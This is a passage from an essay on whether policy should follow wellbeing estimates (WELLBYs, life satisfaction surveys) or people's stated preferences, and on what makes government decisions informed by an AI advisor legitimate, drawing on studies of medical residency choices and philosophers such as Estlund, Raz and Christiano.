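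A lack of self-control doesn't explain the results either. The researchers asked many respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from what they expected to choose, but the other factors still predicted which option they wanted to choose.

Asking the same people both questions may slightly exaggerate the conflict, because two similar questions can lead people to think their answers should differ. The average gap between choice and expected wellbeing was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when separate groups answered them.

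The results also matter for the price of a WELLBY. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their wellbeing. The UK's official price is based on two estimates, and the higher one comes from the link between income and life satisfaction. If people value money for reasons other than satisfaction, this method will probably give a higher price than they would choose to pay.

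### Medical students and real choices

Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so the same four economists then studied a real one. Near the end of medical school, American students rank the hospital training programmes, called *residencies*, where they would like to spend the next three to seven years. A computer then matches them to hospitals using a procedure that gives students almost no reason to misstate their preferences. Students deliberate for months and have plenty of advice, so their rankings are about as well informed as human choices get.

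In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and his co-authors surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools just after the deadline for submitting residency rankings, before they knew their results. The students listed their top four residencies and scored each from 1 to 100 on how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with life, and where the residency would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also scored nine features of each residency, such as its prestige and location.

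The researchers estimated how much weight each feature had in the students' actual rankings, and how much it had in the rankings implied by their wellbeing scores. In these figures, 1 is the average weight of the nine features:

| Feature | Actual choice | Expected happiness | Expected life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Appeal to spouse or partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
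| Future career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Location | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Economists call the ratio between two such weights a *marginal rate of substitution*, and use it to work out how much of one thing people would give up for another. Based on the students' choices, about 6 extra points of prestige would make up for losing 10 points of social life, but based on expected life satisfaction, it would take nearly 40. The second figure is imprecise because prestige had so little effect on life satisfaction, but the difference is too large to ignore. Across the nine features, the median difference from the choice-based weights was 73% for weights based on life satisfaction, 99% for those based on happiness, and 63% for those based on the ladder.

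To test whether the students were simply accepting a few hard years for the sake of a happier career, Benjamin and his co-authors also asked them to predict their happiness in later periods, up to and including retirement. Combining all the periods still gave a median error of 87%.

Even so, when students expected one residency to be better for their life satisfaction than another, they had also ranked it higher 77% of the time. The figure was 71% for happiness and 80% for the ladder. This is compatible with the large errors in the weights, because a residency that is better in one way is often better in others, and then almost any set of weights will favour it. The weights determine the choice when getting more of one thing means giving up another, as is usual in policy. An advisor could therefore predict many choices correctly from wellbeing data and still be badly wrong about how much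 extra noise people would accept for a shorter commute.

Only about 18% of the invited students answered, and they may not be typical of medical students, let alone of the public. The study compared their choices with the wellbeing they expected, not with how they felt once they had started work. The gap might be even larger with experienced wellbeing. Benjamin and his co-authors cite research on student housing by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), which found that the quality of social life was more closely related to students' actual happiness than to the happiness they had expected.

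The group has since tried to find out what people want besides happiness and satisfaction. In *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected more than half a million choices from 896 people online, covering 126 aspects of life. A typical question asked people to choose between a small rise in their family's happiness and a small rise in how far others honour their culture and traditions. People considered happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning important, but they put the highest value on their family's wellbeing, health, and financial freedom and security. People may exaggerate how much they care about their families, so the researchers give a range of estimates, some of which correct for this.

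But some of these concerns may already affect the answers to wellbeing surveys. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked people what they had in mind when they answered common wellbeing questions. Many had taken their family or friends into account however the researchers worded the question, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*. Some people were describing the present, while others were describing the years ahead or their whole lives.

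### Four causes of disagreement

When someone prefers a policy that would do less for their own life satisfaction, there are four common causes.

The first reason is that people can be wrong about the facts of a policy. Many Americans used to think that the federal estate tax on large inheritances affected most families, when it applied to roughly one death in a thousand. Kuziemko, Norton, Saez and Stantcheva (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, told some survey participants how few people pay it, and support for the tax roughly doubled. But correcting a mistake doesn't always change a preference. In the same research, information about income inequality greatly changed how people saw the problem but only slightly changed which policies they wanted.

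People can also understand a policy and still mispredict how it will make them feel. *Ecological Engineering* attributes many such errors to people not foreseeing that they will adapt, so they expect a change to affect their happiness more, or for longer, than it does. Someone who supports the £10 rebate may know exactly how much money she will get and still overestimate how much she will enjoy it.

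Stockholm's congestion charge gained public support after residents had experienced it. The city charged drivers to cross into and out of its centre for a trial period from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. In *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014), the Swedish transport economist Jonas Eliasson reports that about 36% of residents would have voted for the charge in the autumn before the trial. In the referendum after the trial, 53% voted for it. The charge became permanent in 2007, and by 2011 support was around 70%. The referendum result also depended on who could vote, since most voters in the neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums were against the charge.

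Some drivers had probably expected the charge to be worse than it was, and others may have made the factual mistake of doubting that it would reduce traffic. But people also tend to accept whatever arrangement is already in place. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) surveyed residents of Gothenburg before and after that city introduced a similar charge. Support rose there too, although the costs and benefits were about what people had expected, and the study concluded that most of the change came from a preference for the status quo. A rise in support after a trial is therefore weaker evidence of an earlier mistake than it seems.

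The third cause is that people value things other than their own satisfaction. In the United States, women's average reported happiness has fallen since the 1970s, both in absolute terms and relative to men's, while their political and economic freedoms have expanded. Nobody has shown that the freedoms caused the fall. But in a small pilot, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to compare a world with these freedoms and one without them. Some students chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, and most of these chose the world with the freedoms.

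Finally, people may care about others. In 2015, 62% of voters in an Irish referendum supported same-sex marriage, and most of them were never going to marry someone of their own sex. Some wanted gay friends or relatives to be happier, and others held the broader value that the law should treat everyone equally. Concern for others need not conflict with total wellbeing, which includes those people's gains. A resident who votes to give up her £10 so that the ministry can fund therapy is choosing less life satisfaction for herself but more WELLBYs in total.

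### Which causes are errors, and how to tell them apart

Factual mistakes and mistaken forecasts both involve false beliefs. If a voter opposes a tax because she wrongly thinks she will have to pay it, her vote fails to serve her own aims, and she would probably change it if she knew the truth. But a voter who values freedom or wants to help her neighbours might vote the same way even if she knew everything about a policy and its effect on her. There may be other reasons to criticise her values, but a lower life satisfaction score doesn't show that she is wrong, because she wasn't trying to maximise her life satisfaction.

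An advisor can't identify the cause from the direction of a vote, and a model that only predicts votes would not reveal it either. But some inexpensive checks can help:

| Cause | Why someone might prefer the rebate | What an advisor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Factual mistake | Thinks therapy rarely helps people with depression | Ask what people believe about the policy, give a random half the correct facts, and compare preferences |
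| Mistaken forecast | Expects £10 to make more difference to her life than it will | Compare people's predictions with the wellbeing of similar people who have experienced the policy |
| Other values | Thinks the government should give every resident the same | Ask which option people would choose and which would make them more satisfied, then ask the reason for any difference |
| Concern for others | Wants poorer neighbours to have the cash | Ask people to choose for themselves and for society, and vary who benefits |

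Adler and colleagues used a check of this kind. Healthy people often underestimate how happy someone can be with a chronic illness, which might explain why many participants chose a healthy, unhappy life over a happy one in poor health. To test this, they gave a random half of the participants two short paragraphs saying that many people adapt to illness or disability and live fulfilling lives. Those participants were more likely to choose the happy life, but the information had a much smaller effect than participants' own physical health. Mistaken forecasts seem to explain some of the preference for health, but probably not most of it, although two short paragraphs may not be enough to change how someone imagines being ill.

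These checks give only proportions, so they don't establish any individual voter's reasons, and one person can have several at once. Officials should also apply the checks to both sides. An advisor that looks for mistakes only among people who disagree with its wellbeing estimates will find mistakes only there, even if supporters of the therapy programme are just as misinformed.

### When people learn to want less

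Long deprivation can lower what people ask for. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call preferences that adjust to what seems possible *adaptive preferences*. A woman who has never had the chance of paid work may tell a pollster that she doesn't want any, and villagers who have never had clean water may not ask for it. Adaptive preferences are hard to place among the four causes. The woman may have no false beliefs about the policy on offer, but her preference might have been different if she had grown up with more choices.

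Measured wellbeing may not correct for this, because reports of satisfaction can adapt in the same way. The economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in Indian society. Sen argued that the widows had come to accept their condition and no longer thought of it as something to complain about. Life satisfaction surveys rely on the same kind of self-assessment.

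People can adapt to hardship without resigning themselves to it. In the study by Adler and colleagues, people in worse physical health were more likely to choose a happy life in poor health. They may have lowered their hopes, or they may have learned from experience that such a life can be good. An advisor that assumed the first explanation would dismiss the views of the people who know most about living in poor health.

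Deprivation can lower both what people ask for and how satisfied they say they are, so the two kinds of evidence can agree and both be misleading. A poor town whose residents ask for little and rate their lives 7 out of 10 would look like a low priority by either measure. An advisor can check for this by comparing both with evidence that doesn't depend on self-assessment, such as rates of illness, life expectancy and school attendance. If the town does badly on those, that is a reason to investigate further, but not to conclude that officials know better. Some people want little because they have thought about it, and calling preferences "adaptive" could give a ministry an excuse to ignore any poor community it disagrees with. It is safer to offer some residents the missing opportunity and ask them again once they have had time to use it.

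## The argument for acting on wellbeing estimates, and the objections to it

An advisor that recommends the therapy programme when 65% of respondents prefer the rebate has to justify overriding the poll. The usual justification has four steps:

1. Government should make people's lives go better.
2. Life satisfaction is a good enough measure of how well they go.
3. Estimates of life satisfaction predict what is good for people better than their stated wants do.
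4. Advice to government should therefore rank policies by their estimated effect on life satisfaction.

### The case for wellbeing as the goal of government

*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) argues that Western thinkers have assumed for about 300 years that a state should try to make its people happier. The open question was whether it could do so directly or had to rely on proxies such as economic growth. Growth can be a poor proxy. The American economist Richard Easterlin found that average happiness in the United States did not rise between 1956 and 1970, although GDP grew by nearly half. Economists still dispute how widely that pattern holds.

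Several kinds of evidence suggest that survey answers carry real information about wellbeing. Ratings of a person's happiness by friends, relatives and interviewers correlate with the person's own. The answers also predict behaviour. Dissatisfied workers are more likely to quit, and people whose wellbeing falls most when they lose a job leave unemployment soonest. Frijters and colleagues also prefer life satisfaction to a list of goods drawn up by experts on moral grounds, because it lets people judge their lives by their own standards.

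Frijters and colleagues admit that people can lie, that survey design can sway answers, and that small effects need very large samples to detect. They reply that QALYs, the health measure behind the lower WELLBY price, were also crude at first. Health officials adopted them anyway, critics attacked them, researchers improved them, and new treatments now have to be shown to be worthwhile. Frijters and colleagues want governments to adopt life satisfaction in the same way, until a better measure is available, and to publish a list of the best current estimate of each effect. Critics would then have to offer a better estimate, which is harder than finding fault with a study.

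To rank policies, officials would take the total budget as fixed by politicians and calculate each policy's extra happiness per pound. They would fund the best policy first and work down until the money ran out. The last policy they could afford would set a cut-off, λ, for all later decisions:

extra WELLBYs ÷ net cost > λ

The therapy programme produces 320 WELLBYs per £1 million and the rebate produces 100. If the cut-off λ were 200, therapy would qualify and the rebate would not. The Treasury's price of £13,000 per WELLBY implies a lower cut-off of about 77, which both would pass. λ can also be used to value revenue. If it were 200, a tax that reduced wellbeing by 500 WELLBYs but raised £5 million would be worth having, because spending that money could produce 1,000.

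Such a system would probably move money towards mental health. In British data, diagnosed depression and anxiety account for 46% of the explained differences in adults' life satisfaction, and household income accounts for 10%. But all the measured factors together explain 19% of the total variation. A problem can also account for a large share of the variation and still be expensive to treat.

The first step of the argument is the least controversial, but it doesn't establish that wellbeing is the government's *only* aim. An advisor who aimed only at wellbeing would recommend closing an unpopular newspaper if the relief of the many people who hated it outweighed the distress of its few readers. Defenders can avoid this by ranking only the policies that respect people's rights, but they then accept that something besides wellbeing limits what a government may do.

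"Better" is also ambiguous when a policy affects how many people exist. If births tripled and each person had half as many WELLBYs, the total would rise by half. Frijters and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suspect that most people would reject both judging policies by the total alone and ignoring the number of people.

### What an answer of 7 is evidence of

Suppose a scientist dies believing that her vaccine works. In one case it does, and in the other it failed and her colleagues hid the results from her. Her thoughts and feelings are the same in both cases. Did her life go equally well in both?

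Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, uses the term *experientialism* for the view that only mental states affect how well a life goes, which implies that the scientist's life went equally well in both versions. He attributes this view to Richard Layard, who co-wrote *A Happy Choice*. People who think that wellbeing consists in getting what you want would disagree, because the scientist wanted a vaccine that worked and got one in only one version of her life.

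A life satisfaction survey could be evidence of how far people have got what they want, which Adler calls *preference utility*, or of how good their mental states are, which he calls *experience utility*. He doubts that life satisfaction surveys measure either well. People want different things and use the scale differently, so two people who answer 7 may have fulfilled their wishes to very different degrees. He thinks surveys that ask people directly about their preferences are much better for measuring preference utility.

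If the surveys are taken as evidence of mental states, they can support a complete ranking of policies only on the view that wellbeing consists entirely of mental states. That view, experientialism, is highly controversial. Adler finds it more plausible that mental states are one part of wellbeing among several, although he has doubts about how to measure even that part. An advisor that took his view could report effects on life satisfaction, but it would still have to weigh them against effects on, for example, health and freedom.

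Frijters and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They want to use each person's overall evaluation of their life, which can include achievements as well as moods. But the scientist's evaluation depends on what she *believes* she has achieved, so she would give the same answer in both stories. Defenders could reply that lifelong deception is too rare to matter for most budgets. They also distrust the alternative of asking people to put a price on something like clean air, because the answers tend to be biased.

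The most detailed reply from economists comes from supporters of wellbeing research. In *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (2019), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues want governments to collect the data but think it is too early to base policy on a single survey question. They define wellbeing by *idealised choice*, which is what people would choose for themselves if they were fully informed, clear-headed and unbiased. Life satisfaction is an incomplete measure by this standard, because medical students who had deliberated for months still gave up some of it for prestige and for their partners.

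Frijters and colleagues had already offered a partial answer. In the earlier study of hypothetical choices, expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in what students chose, and adding eleven other aspects of life raised this only to 41%. This is good evidence for using happiness to predict choices, but weaker evidence for using it to set trade-offs, where the residency study found large errors.

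Benjamin and colleagues would replace the single question with an index. A price index for consumption multiplies the quantity of each good by its price, and their index multiplies each aspect of life by the value the person puts on a small change in it:

index = (weight of life satisfaction × its score) + (weight of freedom × its score) + …

Suppose a woman would give up one point of life satisfaction for two points of freedom. If life satisfaction has a weight of 1, freedom has a weight of 0.5. A curfew that raised her life satisfaction by 0.2 points and lowered her sense of freedom by 0.6 would change her index by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so it would count as a harm on the index but as a benefit on the life satisfaction question alone.

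The index needs much longer surveys. The researchers first listed over 100 possible questions, then expanded the list to more than 2,000 candidate aspects of life, which they hope to cut to a manageable number. The index also measures each person's gains only against that person's own priorities, so it needs a further rule for when one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Its weights come from stated choices, so it already contains expressed preferences. A later review by the same four economists, *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (2024), concludes that policy use will probably require more data and research.

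A policy can also change the standards by which people judge their lives, a problem raised in *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026). Schooling may be an example. Frijters and colleagues list an extra year of compulsory education in the UK as lowering life satisfaction by 0.03 points, and have high confidence in the estimate. If the effect lasted sixty years, each pupil would lose 1.8 WELLBYs before discounting. Perhaps the extra year made people's lives worse, or perhaps it taught them to expect more. The estimate is the same either way, but only the first explanation is a reason to let children leave school earlier. Even then, a full calculation would have to include benefits to other people, such as lower crime.

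### Whether the estimates are a better guide than people's wants

The third step relies partly on the mistaken forecasts described in the previous section. Frijters and colleagues add that people compete for status. In the Netherlands, the neighbours of people who won a luxury car in a lottery were much more likely to buy a new car. If people spend partly to keep up with each other, their individual wants will overstate how much everyone would gain if they all had more to spend.

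The effect of money is also where wellbeing estimates disagree most awkwardly, because studies find very different coefficients on the logarithm of income. Frijters and colleagues favour a Swedish study of 3,362 lottery winners, with average prizes of almost $100,000. It found that a 10% rise in lifetime income added about 0.04 points in every remaining year of life, which implies a coefficient of about 0.42. British surveys that follow people over time give 0.1 to 0.2, and the Treasury's wellbeing guidance uses 1.96. If the million residents in the invented example had average 2019 earnings, the £10 rebate would produce:

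| Evidence on income | Coefficient | WELLBYs from the rebate |
|---|---|---|
| British surveys over time | 0.1 to 0.2 | 33 to 65 |
| Swedish lottery | 0.42 | 137 |
| Treasury guidance | 1.96 | 639 |

Therapy comes out ahead in every row. But with the smallest coefficients, almost any public service would beat giving people cash. Benjamin and colleagues quote Frijters and colleagues as conceding that the values these results imply fail the "smell test". Until researchers can explain the disagreement, an advisor has little basis for telling people that they are wrong to ask for money.

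Singh and Alexandrova (2020), in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, object to three assumptions they find in the case made by Frijters and colleagues. One is that policy should rest on the *net* effect of each factor on happiness, which can hide important differences. In Frijters and colleagues' list, moving from full-time to part-time work lowers life satisfaction by 0.174 points for people who want more hours and raises it by 0.066 for people who don't. An hour's commute by car lowers life satisfaction by 0.012 points in Britain and 0.151 in Germany. Defenders can reply that the list already separates these cases and could separate more. This works as long as someone has surveyed the relevant group, which may not have happened for a small town or an unusual policy.

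Singh and Alexandrova also reject the assumption that central experts should run wellbeing policy. Their criticism is only partly fair, because Frijters and colleagues want firms, councils and communities to experiment. Their model is Kew Gardens, which in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries helped distribute plants around the British Empire and collected reports of where they grew. But the centre would still choose how to measure the success of whatever local people decided to try.

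The remaining assumption, that the only credible critics are people who don't value happiness, is wrong. Benjamin and colleagues are credible critics who have spent years trying to measure wellbeing better. Frijters and colleagues complain of "ideological resistance" from people who consider the pursuit of happiness childish, but they also list serious technical problems themselves, so they probably don't hold this assumption in its strict form.

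### The social planner and the citizen

In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) develop these objections into a critique of what they call the *social planner perspective*. The planner is an imaginary, benevolent expert who stands outside society, measures everyone's welfare and picks the policies that maximise it. Economists have long reasoned this way about income, and Fabian and colleagues argue that most wellbeing advocates have kept the same approach but replaced income with wellbeing as the measure.

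Critics mainly object that planners can't separate facts from values as they claim to. Choosing life satisfaction over health or freedom is already a judgement about what makes a life good, and citizens know at least as much about that as economists do. Critics also object to scoring policies one at a time. Suppose a clinic alone would produce 100 WELLBYs and a bus route alone 50, but together they would produce 400 because patients could reach the clinic. Ranked separately, both might miss the cut-off. Analysts can score obvious pairs together, but twenty policies can be combined in more than a million ways.

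The alternative is a *citizen perspective*, in which the people affected help to define wellbeing, measure it and choose the policies. Fabian and colleagues favour *coproduction*, where citizens, the staff who deliver a service and academics share power over the result. Some of them tried this with people in financial hardship and Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. They began with a broad survey of what mattered to people, and a working group then examined the answers in depth. A workshop gathered comments from others with a stake, and a second broad survey checked whether the conclusions held for more people.

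The exercise produced objections that experts might have missed. One participant said she had once thought the domestic abuse she suffered was normal, and so had not been dissatisfied with it. Staff warned that a long questionnaire would drive away people in a crisis, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace the single question with an index. In a separate project, Indigenous groups wanted a wellbeing measure to include the quality of recent fishing at local water holes.

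Defenders of the planner can fairly reply that a treasury can't choose between better fishing and more debt advice if each community has its own measure. Local participation can also give too much power to people with something to protect, such as homeowners who block new housing. Fabian and colleagues recognise this risk but expect discussion with outsiders to change residents' minds, as it did at some proposed waste sites in Canada.

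Fabian and colleagues also accept that central measurement has prevented harm. Many people believed that "Scared straight" programmes kept delinquent teenagers out of crime until a randomised trial found that they had the opposite effect. So they would keep the planner for matters such as defence and national statistics, and involve citizens when a decision is important enough to justify the cost, when individual and collective interests conflict, or when the scale is local. They don't compare how people fared under the two approaches, so their case rests more on respect for citizens and on local knowledge than on proof of better results.

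### Whose idea of wellbeing

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend *pragmatic subjectivism*, the view that a wellbeing policy should promote what the people it is meant to help see as good for them. That means pleasure for someone who thinks only pleasure matters, and excellence for someone who thinks a good life consists in excellence. Policymakers can therefore pursue wellbeing without choosing a definition of it for everyone.

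The view is "pragmatic" because it is about how governments should act and leaves open what wellbeing really is. Haybron and Tiberius think respect for persons would require officials to defer to people's own conceptions of wellbeing even if philosophers proved that wellbeing was objective. By this they mean deferring to a person's *personal welfare values*, the values that the person sees as bearing on how well their own life goes, rather than to every passing preference.

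The 2,000 inhabitants of an imaginary island teach their children only in the island's own language until the age of ten. Researchers have found that this lowers the islanders' average life satisfaction by 0.1 points, mainly because it limits their choice of jobs. The islanders have read the research and want to keep the schools as they are. Switching to the national language would produce 200 WELLBYs a year, so an advisor that ranked policies by life satisfaction would recommend it.

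A pragmatic subjectivist would first ask why the islanders value their language. If they think speaking it makes their own lives better, even though they are less satisfied, then the ministry promotes their wellbeing by supporting the schools. But if they see speaking it as a sacrifice they owe to their ancestors, the language is not a personal welfare value, and the ministry has no *wellbeing* reason to protect it. The ministry may still have to leave the schools alone, because respecting people includes letting them make sacrifices.

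Defenders of life satisfaction could object that the islanders would report being more satisfied if the language made their lives better. But people can believe that a hard life is the right one for them and still rate it 6 out of 10. Frijters and colleagues also give the islanders' views some weight, since they consider it important that people broadly agree that government exists for their combined wellbeing.

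Children are a harder case because they bear much of the burden of the policy and are too young to have settled values for officials to defer to. Some parents may also disagree with the majority, and under pragmatic subjectivism their values count as much as their neighbours'. Offering a class in the national language to families who want one would respect more people's values than either keeping or replacing the schools for everyone, unless so many families chose it that the local language died out.

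### Nudges, boosts and paternalism

Some psychologists have argued that cigarette taxes can make smokers happier. Fabian and colleagues point out that these psychologists don't suggest asking the smokers. Taxing people to make them happier, regardless of what they want, is paternalistic in the sense used here.

Governments already accept a mild form of paternalism called a *nudge*, a small change in how people encounter a choice that leaves every option open. Hiding cigarettes behind a shop counter is one example. Supporters argue that nudges help people do what they would want on reflection, as when a smoker who hopes to quit doesn't buy a packet because none are on display. The same reasoning might justify wellbeing policy.

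Fabian and Pykett (2021) argue in *Be Happy* that it mostly can't. A nudge is supposed to serve the person's own goals, whereas a policy that maximises life satisfaction may conflict with those goals. For example, a government could increase immigration because it expected this to make everyone happier, even if citizens wanted less immigration. Wellbeing surveys let people judge their own lives, but researchers decide which possible causes to test, and nobody asks respondents for their reasons.

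Their other objection is that the evidence is often too weak. One well-known analysis explained only 3% of the variation in children's wellbeing. Such a low figure is a better objection to using that kind of analysis to divide a whole budget than to wellbeing estimates in general, because a trial can measure the effect of therapy well even if therapy explains little of why people's wellbeing differs.

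Fabian and Pykett see more promise in *boosts*, which train people's own abilities. A boost should teach a lasting skill, avoid treating people as defective, and have their informed cooperation. Healthy Minds, a four-year course for English secondary schools that teaches life skills such as managing emotions, could qualify if every pupil took it. By contrast, the UK government made some unemployed people attend positive-psychology sessions to keep their benefits. Those sessions taught skills, but the claimants could not freely refuse, and the government treated their attitude as the problem when the cause may have been a lack of jobs.

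The therapy programme would probably count as a boost if patients chose to join it, because cognitive behavioural therapy teaches techniques they can keep using. But it could become a substitute for changing people's circumstances. Fabian and Pykett warn that therapy for someone depressed about a spinal injury may cost less than repairing the spine, so ranking programmes by cost per WELLBY could lead the government to help people tolerate problems it ought to fix.

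Boosts can justify particular programmes but not the ranking as a whole, because policies such as a bypass or an income tax don't train anyone. Fabian and Pykett recommend a separate step in which the public debates and vets proposals drawn from life satisfaction data before the government acts on them.

For most people who would lose the £10 rebate, the policy would not be paternalistic, because the ministry would be overriding their wishes to pay for somebody else's treatment, not for their own good. Their complaint would be that the ministry had no right to overrule them about how to spend public money, and better estimates of wellbeing would not resolve it.

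## What makes AI-advised decisions legitimate

The residents' complaint is about the ministry's right to decide, so it could be justified even if therapy was the better choice. Similarly, a judge who takes a bribe to acquit an innocent man acts wrongly even though the verdict is correct.

*Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2024) argues that people who write about automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with other good qualities such as fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency.

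The right to decide has two parts, legitimacy and authority. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* explains them using definitions from the philosopher David Estlund. A state is legitimate if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands can create duties. For example, a ministry might be entitled to collect a tax for the therapy programme even if a particular resident had no moral duty to pay it.

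### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes *input legitimacy*, which comes from people's participation in a decision or in choosing who makes it, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from solving their problems. Output legitimacy became important in debates about the European Union, whose institutions have weaker links to voters than national governments but have achieved things such as the common market. Vivien Schmidt, also a political scientist, added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results.

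| Source of legitimacy | What provides it | What the ministry could cite for funding therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The people's choice of policies or of who decides | Residents elected the government |
| Throughput | An open and accountable process | The ministry published its estimates and answered objections |
| Output | Results that solve public problems | Therapy produces 2,200 more WELLBYs than the rebate |

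An AI advisor can improve output legitimacy by finding policies that work better. It has no input legitimacy of its own, because nobody elected it, but the official it advises may have some. Under the strict German rules described in Engel's *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), any interference with freedom or property needs a statute passed by parliament, and officials must owe their positions to a government that parliament chose. A minister with such a mandate can fund therapy even if 65% of poll respondents prefer the rebate, because a poll shows what people want but does not bind her. If the law had given residents a binding referendum on the question, she would have no such right.

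Engel and his colleagues also tested whether people value input for its own sake. In a laboratory experiment, participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax. By default, the tax went to an organisation drawn at random from a list of ten. Participants could pay a small amount to replace the draw with a voting rule, which might give all the money to the most popular organisation or divide it among several. They were willing to pay more for rules that gave them more personal influence, and they complied better with the tax under those rules.

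This looks like a strong desire to participate, but most participants also believed, correctly, that they would find other people's choices of organisation acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go. That is weak support for ranking policies by wellbeing, because these participants paid for the result they preferred, which need not be the one that did the most good.

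### An advisor that is never wrong

One reason to let people vote is that rulers make mistakes. To see what other reasons there are, imagine an advisor whose wellbeing estimates are never wrong. The law gives residents a binding vote between the therapy programme and the rebate. Before the vote, the advisor reports that therapy will produce 3,200 WELLBYs and the rebate 1,000. Every resident reads and believes the report, and 65% vote for the rebate anyway. Does the ministry have the right to ignore the result and fund therapy?

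*Instrumentalists* think that a system of government is legitimate only because of its results. The philosopher Richard Arneson defends this view in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). A vote gives each person some power over other people's lives. Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to such power, and that people should have it only if giving it to them leads to the morally best results in the long run.

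For an instrumentalist, the ministry's right to overrule the vote depends on the consequences. If ignoring the vote made each of the million residents 0.003 points less satisfied for a year, the loss of 3,000 WELLBYs would outweigh the 2,200 gained. If therapy still produced more WELLBYs after counting every such effect, an instrumentalist who cared only about life satisfaction would have no reason to respect the vote. Arneson might have one, because he also counts the fulfilment of people's moral rights among the consequences, and WELLBYs do not measure that.

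Other philosophers think that results alone can't justify power over people. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano explains why. People disagree about what justice requires and tend to judge other people's interests in ways that favour their own, so he argues that citizens can all see that their government treats them as equals only if it gives each of them an equal say.

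The perfect advisor would remove biased guesses about life satisfaction, but residents could still disagree about whether helping 4,000 patients matters more than giving everyone the same. If the ministry overruled the majority on that question, it would treat its officials' opinions as worth more than other citizens' opinions. Christiano also limits what a majority may do, because a vote to take away some people's basic rights would deny their equality. A vote for the rebate probably wouldn't cross that line, though it might if it left the patients without even basic care.

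Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None* (2014), is more concerned with hierarchy. He argues that people have a claim not to be anyone's social inferior, and that an equal opportunity to influence political decisions helps protect them from this. Real AI advisors have owners, and officials choose when to consult them and whether to follow them. If the ministry overruled the vote, these owners and officials would have power over the residents that the residents did not have over them. A formula that no person controlled might instead be like a lottery, which places nobody above anyone else.

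Estlund's own theory, *epistemic proceduralism*, gives some weight to results. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to make better decisions than chance would. But he also requires that everyone with a reasonable outlook could accept the justification for the procedure. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, restates the argument that Estlund wants to resist:

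1. Political decisions can be better or worse by a standard that does not depend on how people made them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions meet that standard.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the power.

Estlund accepts that there may be an independent standard for judging political decisions, and that some people may know more about it, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, so no group of experts can justify its power to everyone.

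The thought experiment makes this reply harder to defend, because every resident agrees that the advisor is an expert on life satisfaction. But a resident can accept that therapy produces more WELLBYs and still reasonably deny that WELLBYs should decide how the ministry spends her taxes. Under Estlund's theory, the vote would therefore be legitimate even if the rebate was a mistake, as long as the voting system generally made better decisions than tossing a coin.

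The best case for deferring to the advisor comes from Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thinks authority exists to serve the people subject to it. Someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgement. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator let her ruling replace their own views of the case, because there would be no point in asking her if they reopened the argument afterwards.

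A minister who only wanted to raise life satisfaction would always do better by following the perfect advisor than by second-guessing it, so by Raz's test she should defer. But Hershovitz points out in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's theory is about practical authority over what to do, not theoretical authority over what to believe. The perfect advisor is a theoretical authority on life satisfaction. It has practical authority only over people whose other reasons matter much less, and a real minister also has reasons to obey the law and keep the government's promises. Raz adds that on some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse is one example, and a community might feel the same way about spending money it has raised together.

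Another objection is that expertise alone never creates practical authority. *Political authority and expertise* quotes a slogan for this view: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." On this view, an instruction can replace your own judgement only if whoever gives it is entitled to hold you to account for disobeying. For example, an investor who ignores a brilliant financial adviser may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser.

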